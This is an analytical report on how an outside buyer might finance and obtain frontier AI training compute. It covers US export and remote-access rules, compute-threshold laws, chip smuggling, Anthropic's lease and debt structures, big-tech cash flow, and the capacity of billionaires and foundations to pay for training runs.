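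### US export controls

Whether a buyer outside the United States can get a training cluster may depend less on money than on where its parent company has its headquarters. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the latest version in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

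Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to countries including China, Russia and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The November rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller reports the transactions.

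In much of the rest of the world, an ordinary commercial buyer needs no licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system, but the government never enforced it and the November rule formally rescinds it. A later draft rule would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Export controls are therefore unlikely to stop a Norwegian company building in Norway, but if the company's parent is Chinese, the seller needs a licence wherever the chips are going.

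Congress may soon tighten the rules on selling AI chips to China. Washington currently considers sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The annual defence bill includes language from that act and two others, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill isn't law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

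### Checks on who is renting

Until November 2026, a company that could not buy American chips could often rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export. American controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries to which the chips could not be exported without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

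The November rule closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts, are exempt.

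"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,824 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the limit is about 760 H100s. In a full year at 35% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A Chinese customer could hardly train a frontier model below this limit at one provider. Splitting the work between a provider's sites would not help much, because the rule adds together data centres that share workloads over a network.

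The rule still works by licensing chips, and may not cover a machine already installed in the United States that nobody is exporting. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote access itself. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

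None of this creates a general duty to find out who is renting. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that American cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute. They recommended a scheme modelled on banking, with a threshold that the government would update as training methods improved. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a similar rule for foreign customers, which would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. In March 2025 AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

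The Commerce Department still appears not to require cloud companies to report suspected misuse. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow the companies to report it voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such a bill would be less necessary if reporting were already compulsory.

The November rule requires overseas data centres to look into whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. They would probably refuse a tenant that wanted more than 200 times the limit and wouldn't say who owned it. A tenant with well-documented owners in a friendly country would mostly face sanctions law and the ordinary checks that a landlord makes before signing a very large contract.

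### Laws with a compute threshold

Other laws impose duties based on the training run itself. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risks". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but only to developers who put their models on the European market. They might never apply to the stranger if it wanted a model for its own use elsewhere.

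California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish some information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A new company with $5 billion from investors and no sales could therefore train a model larger than Grok 4 and still avoid the heavier duties for a while, if its affiliates didn't have large revenues either. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

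A well-funded developer can afford to cross either threshold. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $16 million, and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP about $160 million. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before it starts training, so the laws will not keep a well-funded newcomer out, but they make it more likely that a government hears about the model.

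Even that will give regulators less information as more models qualify. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 10 to 80 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The low figure assumes that investment in the largest clusters levels off, which has not happened so far.

### The compute outside the leading laboratories

Despite these obstacles, the five leading AI laboratories probably use no more than half of the world's AI compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20–30% of what was running. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, but their frontier laboratories used perhaps half of that. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running, at least 8 million were outside the five laboratories, and a Grok 4-sized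 cluster would be about 2% of those. The estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which don't publish how they divide their machines.

This is the best evidence that a newcomer could find the machines, and it should carry considerable weight. Much of the remainder belongs to companies that rent out computers. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and runs Google's own models for businesses.

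Compute that the leading laboratories don't use is not necessarily available. Smaller developers use it to train language models, and other companies use it to run open-weight models. It is also used for image and video generation, work in biology and robotics, and Instagram's recommendations. The rise in chip-hour prices in early 2026 suggests there was little spare capacity. A newcomer would have to outbid existing users, many of whom have contracts, and then find enough chips in one place.

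### Smuggled chips

Some chips also get past export controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been H100s in a single building, they would have made up most of a Grok 4-sized cluster. They probably went to many buyers over the year and included older models. The wide range also shows how little outsiders know about the trade.

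Individual prosecutions have involved much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that they exported or tried to export over about eight months. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. At roughly $30,000 per chip, $160 million buys a little over 5,000 chips, or about 3% of the cluster in the worked example. That is well above the 760-chip threshold in the new rule on remote access, so it could matter to a university or a mid-sized company, but it would not get anyone close to the frontier.

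In a larger case that is still unresolved, American authorities have been investigating whether chips reached China through Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, and House Democrats want records on how officials handled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). US officials have accused a former Megaspeed executive of having links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation China denies.

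Smuggling can be useful to a Chinese technology company because it already has data centres, power and engineers, and lacks only the best chips. Its government is also unlikely to shut down the cluster. A private group in most other countries would have to acquire the data centres, power and engineers too, and it could not own the chips openly or get the manufacturer's help when they failed.

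## Companies and the investors who lend to them

Private companies pay for nearly all of the largest training runs. Their money comes from older businesses such as advertising, from selling new shares, from AI customers and from lenders. Anyone else who wants to fund a frontier model has to bid against these companies for the same chips.

### Where the money comes from

The biggest technology companies have mostly paid for AI out of their own cash flow. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion. At about $2 billion a day, the four companies together spend $0.8 billion, the rental price of Grok 4's final run, roughly every ten hours. Many of the machines they buy will serve customers rather than train models, but a company buying on this scale can easily set some aside for a training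 run.

Companies have raised comparable sums by selling shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest initial proceeds of any IPO, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, had raised $75 billion in June and reached $85.7 billion after its banks used an option to sell more shares. Anthropic hardly needed the money for training runs. Before the offering, it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would pay to rent the chips for more than 160 runs the size of Grok 4's.

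Investors get little control in return. Under the governance rules in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board. Business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. These limits apply equally to a Gulf state's investment fund and a pension fund.

Customers have only recently become a large source of money. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent roughly twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later these costs were 55% of revenue, which had grown to $16.3 billion for the half-year. Anthropic still reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment for the company's rising value, according to press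 reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. Its operating loss was $693 million, or about 4% of revenue. Revenue from customers covered all of its compute, including compute for research, and most of its other costs.

The fourth source is debt, which is growing fast. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first sale in dollars since 2017. Microsoft's lenders can rely on its decades of profits from software. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such record, so their lenders want other kinds of protection.

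### What renting changes

Cloud partners own nearly all the computers that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use computers that their parent companies provide.

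Renting greatly reduces what a developer has to raise at the start. At $38 billion per gigawatt, building the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion, while its reported cloud bill for the year was $16.3 billion. This comparison makes renting look somewhat cheaper than it is, because OpenAI had much less capacity at the start of the year. Even so, renting gave the company capacity that it could not have bought with its own revenue.

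In exchange, a tenant must commit to payments far into the future. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The contracts run until 2033 or later, and Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the terms. Its deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, are easier to end because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027, as Zinner explains. Anthropic could then stop paying, but SpaceX could also take its machines back.

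When a developer rents machines, the company that owns them has to raise the capital to buy them, and it may not want to use its own cash either. In Anthropic's recent deals, that capital comes from insurers, banks and investment funds.

### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan, including $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems.

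In the chip deal, Anthropic first agrees to lease the systems for five years, which gives lenders predictable payments to lend against. A special purpose vehicle, a company created for one transaction, then borrows the $34.5 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. The vehicle buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic, and uses the rent to repay the lenders with interest.

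The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by the summer of 2027. At any moment the equipment should be worth roughly as much as the debt, so the lenders can sell it if Anthropic stops paying.

Used AI chips lose value quickly, however, so most of the lenders also rely on Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPUs and earns more when Google's partners install more of them. Broadcom provides no money up front. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers what those lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

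The debt has three parts, called tranches, with different levels of protection:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with all the debt outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive that $20 billion, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion they were owed. The B lenders would get nothing, because they would recover money only if the racks sold for more than $30 billion, or 87% of the original loan. If chips lose 28% of their value in a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, new racks would fall below that level in about five months, although Anthropic's rent would reduce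 the debt in the meantime. The B lenders are therefore relying mostly on Anthropic to keep paying.

The $4.5 billion is therefore the most informative part of the deal, because it shows that some investors would lend against a young AI company's promise, without a guarantee, for 8.5% a year. That sum would rent the chips for five training runs like Grok 4's.

Tranche B pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2. Part of the difference compensates B lenders for ranking lower in repayment priority, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on what Broadcom's support is worth. On the $24 billion in A2, 2.75 points come to $660 million a year, which is less than four days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could have afforded to borrow at that rate without the guarantee, but it is far from certain that anyone would have lent the full $34.5 billion on those terms. Only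 13% of the debt was lent without Broadcom's support, and a much larger unsupported loan might have needed a much higher rate or found no lenders.

The lenders were counting on a lot of growth. If Anthropic repays the debt in equal yearly amounts at an average interest rate of about 6%, it will pay roughly $8 billion a year in rent, almost its entire annual revenue when it announced the plan. Investors arranged much of the financing in early 2026, before the company's sales rose sharply. Their judgement looks good so far, since by May its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year.

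### The buildings

Anthropic also needs data centres to house the TPUs, and separate project companies at five sites have borrowed the $15.2 billion for them. Several of the developers, including TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, come from bitcoin mining and already had sites with large power connections. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

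The project companies at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Google can pay any missed rent and take over the lease, or make a single payment towards the debt. In return, it received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Google's support begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. That risk may explain why their interest rate is two percentage points higher than the A2 lenders' rate on the loan for the chips.

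These arrangements also let Anthropic work with several developers at once, which is faster than waiting for one to find and build every site. A company short of compute may value this speed more than a lower interest rate.

### Who else could borrow this way

Few other groups can pool money on this scale. Banks, insurers and private-credit funds manage the savings of many millions of people, and they lend where they expect steady payments. Individuals could also buy shares in Anthropic directly. The company set aside up to 20% of its public offering for them, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. That would be about $16 billion. None of these people had to agree on what Anthropic should train, or even care about AI, as long as they expected a return. A charity or volunteer project, by contrast, has to persuade its contributors to give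 money away.

Expected revenue and a guarantor with good credit attracted the lenders. An unknown buyer with $5 billion has neither. Its cash would cover about seven months of rent on a deal like Anthropic's, and lenders would want to know who would pay for the other four years and five months. A buyer that wants only one model has no good answer, so it would have to rent for a short period and pay up front.

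Smaller AI developers have much less revenue to offer lenders. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some have rich parent companies that could guarantee their loans, but export controls would still stop them from spending the money on the best chips.

A wealthy government could take Broadcom's place quite easily. Lenders could rely on its power to tax rather than on its AI revenue, and it could also promise to rent the machines for many years. A billionaire could pledge shares as security, but technology shares might fall in the same crash that made the chips hard to sell, so lenders would probably ask for shares worth much more than the loan. A criminal group could offer lenders almost nothing, because no court would enforce its obligations and no reputable company would guarantee them.

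A guarantor also needs a reason to take the risk. Broadcom and Google benefit when more TPUs are in use, and Anthropic is one of the largest users. A newcomer might get similar help from a chipmaker trying to enter the market, but it would have to convince the chipmaker that it would become a big customer.

Even suppliers as large as these can guarantee only a limited amount of debt. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $34.5 billion deal as the first on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, the chips alone would require about $700 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share of that debt, its guarantees would total nearly $600 billion. The amount at risk at any one time would be lower, because developers would be paying off the earlier leases, but Broadcom would still have a very large exposure to a handful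 of customers in one industry.

### Could finance become the limit?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Later events mostly support this for the leading companies. Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had proposed, and they closed 17% above the IPO price on their first day, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity, according to Fitzgerald. The company had the cash to pay for that capacity.

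The case study covers only one borrower, and an unusually successful one. Developers that tried and failed to find lenders leave much less evidence. The deals also depend on large technology companies with money to spare, and those companies now have less to spare.

In June Epoch AI compared the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle earn from operations with what they spend on property and equipment. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%, so it expected spending to exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that from January to September the five companies spent $556.9 billion and earned $542.9 billion from operations. This was the first time spending had exceeded cash flow in records going back to 2011. The companies saved money by cutting purchases of their own shares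 by 83%, to $13.6 billion.

The strain varies by company. In the third quarter, Amazon spent about $33.5 billion more than it took in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report results, three with negative free cash flow"). None of them is close to running out of cash. Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. Companies also spread the cost of a data centre over its life when they calculate profit, so they can report good profits while spending more cash than they take in.

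If the trends continue from the 2026 figures, the five companies would spend about $1.26 trillion in 2027 and take in about $890 billion, leaving $370 billion to find from savings, shareholders or lenders. In 2028 the shortfall would be about $1 trillion. The $305 billion of bonds expected in 2026 is about 8% of what financially strong companies borrow worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). A trillion dollars would be more than a quarter of that total.

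This is a simple extrapolation, and cash flow could grow faster than it has. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter. The rating agency S&P expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than they earn in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029, according to 王. But investors have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, after its results, and Meta's had fallen 7% the week before. Both companies can still raise money, but when their shares are cheaper, they have to sell more of the business to raise the same amount.

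The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread to others. The Bank put the large cloud companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, counting leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt. Its concern is the stability of the financial system, and it did not predict that lending to AI would stop. But it noted that AI's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make each new data centre more expensive to finance.

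Anthropic's arrangements fit the Bank's description. Google sells it compute, owns its shares, guarantees rent on its data centres and competes with it. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the debt for Anthropic's TPUs is spread across four other companies' filings, and a reported $6.8 billion deal with CoreWeave appears in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. A lender could easily underestimate how many others are relying on the same revenue.

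That revenue is much less secure than the debts it has to pay, because Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its compute bills are fixed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its suppliers have also agreed to provide more financing, but some of the money comes with conditions. Google can hold back part of its $20 billion if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon releases its $15 billion in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Anthropic could therefore lose some of this financing when it needs it most. Guarantees from Broadcom and Google would also be worth least in an industry-wide crisis, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt those companies too.

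Funding is therefore probably not the main limit for the leading companies in 2027, but it could well become one in 2028 if spending keeps growing at its recent rate and revenue does not catch up. A funding shortage would hurt developers that have to raise new money every year, but it would help anyone with cash, because chip time would get cheaper and cloud companies would have clusters to rent that their current tenants could no longer afford.

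## Wealthy individuals and philanthropy

A funding shortage at the leading laboratories would create an opening for anyone with a large fortune. On 1 December 2026 the ten richest people in the world had a combined net worth of $2.8 trillion, according to the Forbes figures in InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) ("Musk increases his fortune to $890 billion"). That is about 3,500 times the $0.8 billion it would cost to rent the chips for Grok 4's final run. Net worth is the market value of everything a person owns minus their debts. These fortunes consist mostly of shares in one or two companies, so their owners' disposable funds are much smaller.

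Share prices can also change a fortune quickly. Elon Musk had more than $1 trillion in early October (Burleigh, 2026, *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*) and $890 billion by December. The difference is more than Anthropic and OpenAI together spend on compute in a year. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, lost $44 billion in November, when the company's shares fell by 25%. Many of the largest fortunes depend on technology shares, so a slump that made chips cheap to rent would probably shrink those fortunes too.

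Some shares can't be sold for a time. Before SpaceX's public offering, Musk agreed not to sell any of his shares in the company until 2027, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Even after that he would have to sell slowly, because he holds so many. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists about 4.8 billion shares that he holds outright. A tenth of those would be 477 million, not far below the 556 million that the company offered to the public in June with the help of more than 20 banks.

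### Selling a tenth

Suppose that each billionaire could sell a tenth of their holdings at today's prices. Ten of them could easily pay for a final run, since even Larry Ellison, in tenth place, would raise $15 billion. To estimate how many others could do it, we need to know how many people have fortunes of each size. Forbes (2026) counted 3,428 billionaires in March, and 20 of them had more than $100 billion, according to Manx Radio's *Latest world's richest people rankings revealed as number of uber wealthy grows*. Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, and the one that passes through both of those points is:

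number of people with more than *w* billion dollars ≈ 3,428 × *w*^(−1.12)

The first three rows of the table use this formula. The last two use the December ranking, because the formula is unreliable for the largest fortunes.

| What the money would buy | Price | Fortune needed | People who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's final run, on rented chips | $0.8 billion | $8 billion | about 330 |
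| A final run on the mid-2026 trend | $4 billion | $40 billion | about 55 |
| Research compute for a programme on Grok 4's scale | $3.5–8.4 billion | $35–84 billion | about 25–65 |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | $380 billion | 1 |
| A year of Anthropic's compute, at its latest rate | $40 billion | $400 billion | 1 |

Musk is the one person in the last two rows. Jeff Bezos, with $377 billion, misses the data centre by $300 million.

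Tax reduces these numbers somewhat, because an American founder who paid almost nothing for their shares would owe federal tax of up to 23.8% on nearly all the proceeds. At that rate, about 250 people could pay for the Grok 4 run and 40 for the larger one. Two billionaires could pay for more together. Bezos and Larry Page would raise $62 billion between them, or $47 billion after tax, which is enough for a gigawatt or for a year of Anthropic's compute.

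A few hundred people could pay for one large training run, but hardly anyone could keep up with a leading laboratory for long by selling shares. Even selling a tenth of Musk's fortune would raise only about $68 billion after tax. That would cover Anthropic's compute bill for 20 months if the bill stayed at $40 billion a year, but for less than 11 months if it kept growing fourfold annually.

### Spending through a company

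The richest people can usually do better by controlling a company that pays for the training. SpaceX, which Musk controls, put $16.4 billion into data centres and other capital spending for AI between July and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Spending at that pace would use up the whole $68 billion in about a year.

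Musk could direct SpaceX's money to AI without selling anything because he controls the company. SpaceX has two classes of voting shares, and most of his carry ten votes each, which gave him about 82% of the votes after its public offering. He owns about 40% of the shares, excluding more than a billion that he will keep only if SpaceX meets targets such as establishing a city of a million people on Mars. Other shareholders therefore bear about 60% of what SpaceX spends on AI, but they can't outvote him. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through a similar arrangement.

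A billionaire could pay for a training run from a personal fortune or through a company they control. The fortune is a one-off sum, while the company can raise money from customers, lenders and new shareholders every year. But the company's directors have legal duties to its other owners, and a falling share price makes the next round of spending more expensive to fund.

### OpenAI's first donors

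OpenAI is the best test of whether gifts alone can pay for frontier research, because it originally planned to rely on them. In late 2015, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Elon Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not.

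The organisation received about 13% of that. Federal tax filings show $133.2 million in donations to the non-profit from its start through 2021, according to *Elon Musk used to say he put 100M in* (2023), and at least one named donor, YC Research, gave nothing. Musk conceded in court that he had spoken of committing up to a billion dollars. He said he had actually contributed $38 million and explained that he had lost faith in the mission, according to TechYes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026).

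The pledges might have been enough for the laboratory that the founders first had in mind. In early 2017, however, they began to calculate how much compute artificial general intelligence might need, and concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year. None of them thought a non-profit could raise that much. Late that year they discussed a for-profit company with Musk, who wanted majority ownership and initial control of the board. He withheld his funding during the talks, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and running costs. Musk proposed that OpenAI join Tesla and use it as a "cash cow", then left in February 2018. That December he wrote to his former colleagues that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately" and that even several hundred million dollars would be too little.

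OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had good reason to choose emails that helped its case. Still, the tax filings and Musk's testimony support the main point about money. The dispute also shows the risk of depending on one rich donor, who can stop paying during an argument about control.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called building AGI "actually a really expensive endeavor" because of the computing it required, according to Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019). Donations to the non-profit had nearly stopped by 2019, and it received $3,066 in 2021.

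### xAI and Colossus

Musk tried again in 2023 with xAI, this time as a business. xAI is the strongest example of a rich founder entering frontier AI, but it also used a great deal of other people's money. It announced share sales of $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion in December 2024, raised $10 billion in mid-2025, half of it debt, and announced a further $20 billion share sale in January 2026. Gulf state funds were among the buyers of the shares. Musk's personal contribution doesn't seem to be public, though SpaceX and Tesla reportedly invested about $2 billion each.

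xAI also leased much of its hardware. Three agreements with the investment firm Valor, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board, commit it to payments of $20.2 billion over the life of the equipment. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. So even the richest person in the world built a laboratory with roughly $37 billion from share sales and more than $25 billion of debt and lease payments.

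Musk may not have needed outside money. His AI business, which includes the social network X, had $12.7 billion of capital spending in 2025 and lost a further $1.2 billion before depreciation and some other costs, for a total of about $14 billion. Musk had about $342 billion in March 2025, based on the yearly gain reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Forbes reveals world's richest people of 2026* (2026). A tenth of that would have covered the total nearly twice over, even after tax. But SpaceX was still private, so the most obvious shares to sell were Tesla's, and selling those would have reduced his control of that company. Raising money from outside investors let him keep his shares and spread the risk.

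Musk did clearly contribute speed. SpaceX reports that it built the first Colossus cluster in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91. The company compares this with about two years for an ordinary 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. The comparison flatters SpaceX because it sets the first section of a project in an existing building against an entire new data centre, but three or four months is still very fast.

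Colossus II may also have been cheap to build. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX removed the figure from the later version, and it almost certainly excludes the chips, which cost roughly ten times as much. If the figure is right, a fast builder could spend around $11 billion less on a gigawatt site than Epoch AI estimates for everything except the computing hardware.

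xAI still ran short of money. By early 2026, it had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February. In 2025, SpaceX's satellite internet business had made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, but the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. SpaceX's public offering in June raised far more than either amount.

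By then, SpaceX had leased its spare machines to Anthropic. The lease covers Colossus 1 and part of Colossus II, runs until May 2029 and would bring in nearly $45 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX's AI revenue almost tripled in one quarter, to $7.6 billion, and the original Anthropic contract would account for half of that total. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX.

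Renting out Colossus 1 was probably a sensible use of the machines, but an odd result for a company founded to compete with the other laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that xAI was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of OpenAI's total and the lowest of the five leading developers. Colossus 1 made up nearly half of xAI's total. Musk had shown that a determined founder could build frontier-scale compute within a couple of years, but he hadn't found enough customers for his own models to use all of it, and renting part of it to a rival was the most profitable option.

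### Laboratories built on a name

Other founders have started with less money and relied more on reputation. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product. Anthropic now spends more than $3 billion a month on compute. A small laboratory can compete at that level only if it has much better ideas, which is what Safe Superintelligence's investors were betting on.

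In November 2025 Jeff Bezos, who has a fortune as well as a reputation, became joint chief executive of Project Prometheus, a start-up working on AI for engineering and manufacturing. It reportedly had $6.2 billion in funding, some of it from him. The whole sum is less than 2% of his present fortune, yet he brought in other investors. Neither company had released a frontier model by the end of 2025, though $6.2 billion would have paid for several final training runs at the cost of Grok 4's. At that stage, they probably lacked time and a proven method as much as cash.

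### What foundations could spend

Large foundations have steadier funding than start-ups but less freedom in how they use it. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and many pay out little more because they want to last. A foundation paying out 5% would need $80 billion in assets to cover a $4 billion run from one year's spending, and it could fund nothing else that year.

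The Gates Foundation, one of the largest foundations, set a record budget of $9 billion for 2026. That would cover two such runs, or less than three months of Anthropic's compute. Its trustees are very unlikely to spend the money this way, because they would have to take it from vaccines and other health programmes. A foundation could also invest part of its endowment in an AI company instead of giving grants, but it would then be one shareholder among many.

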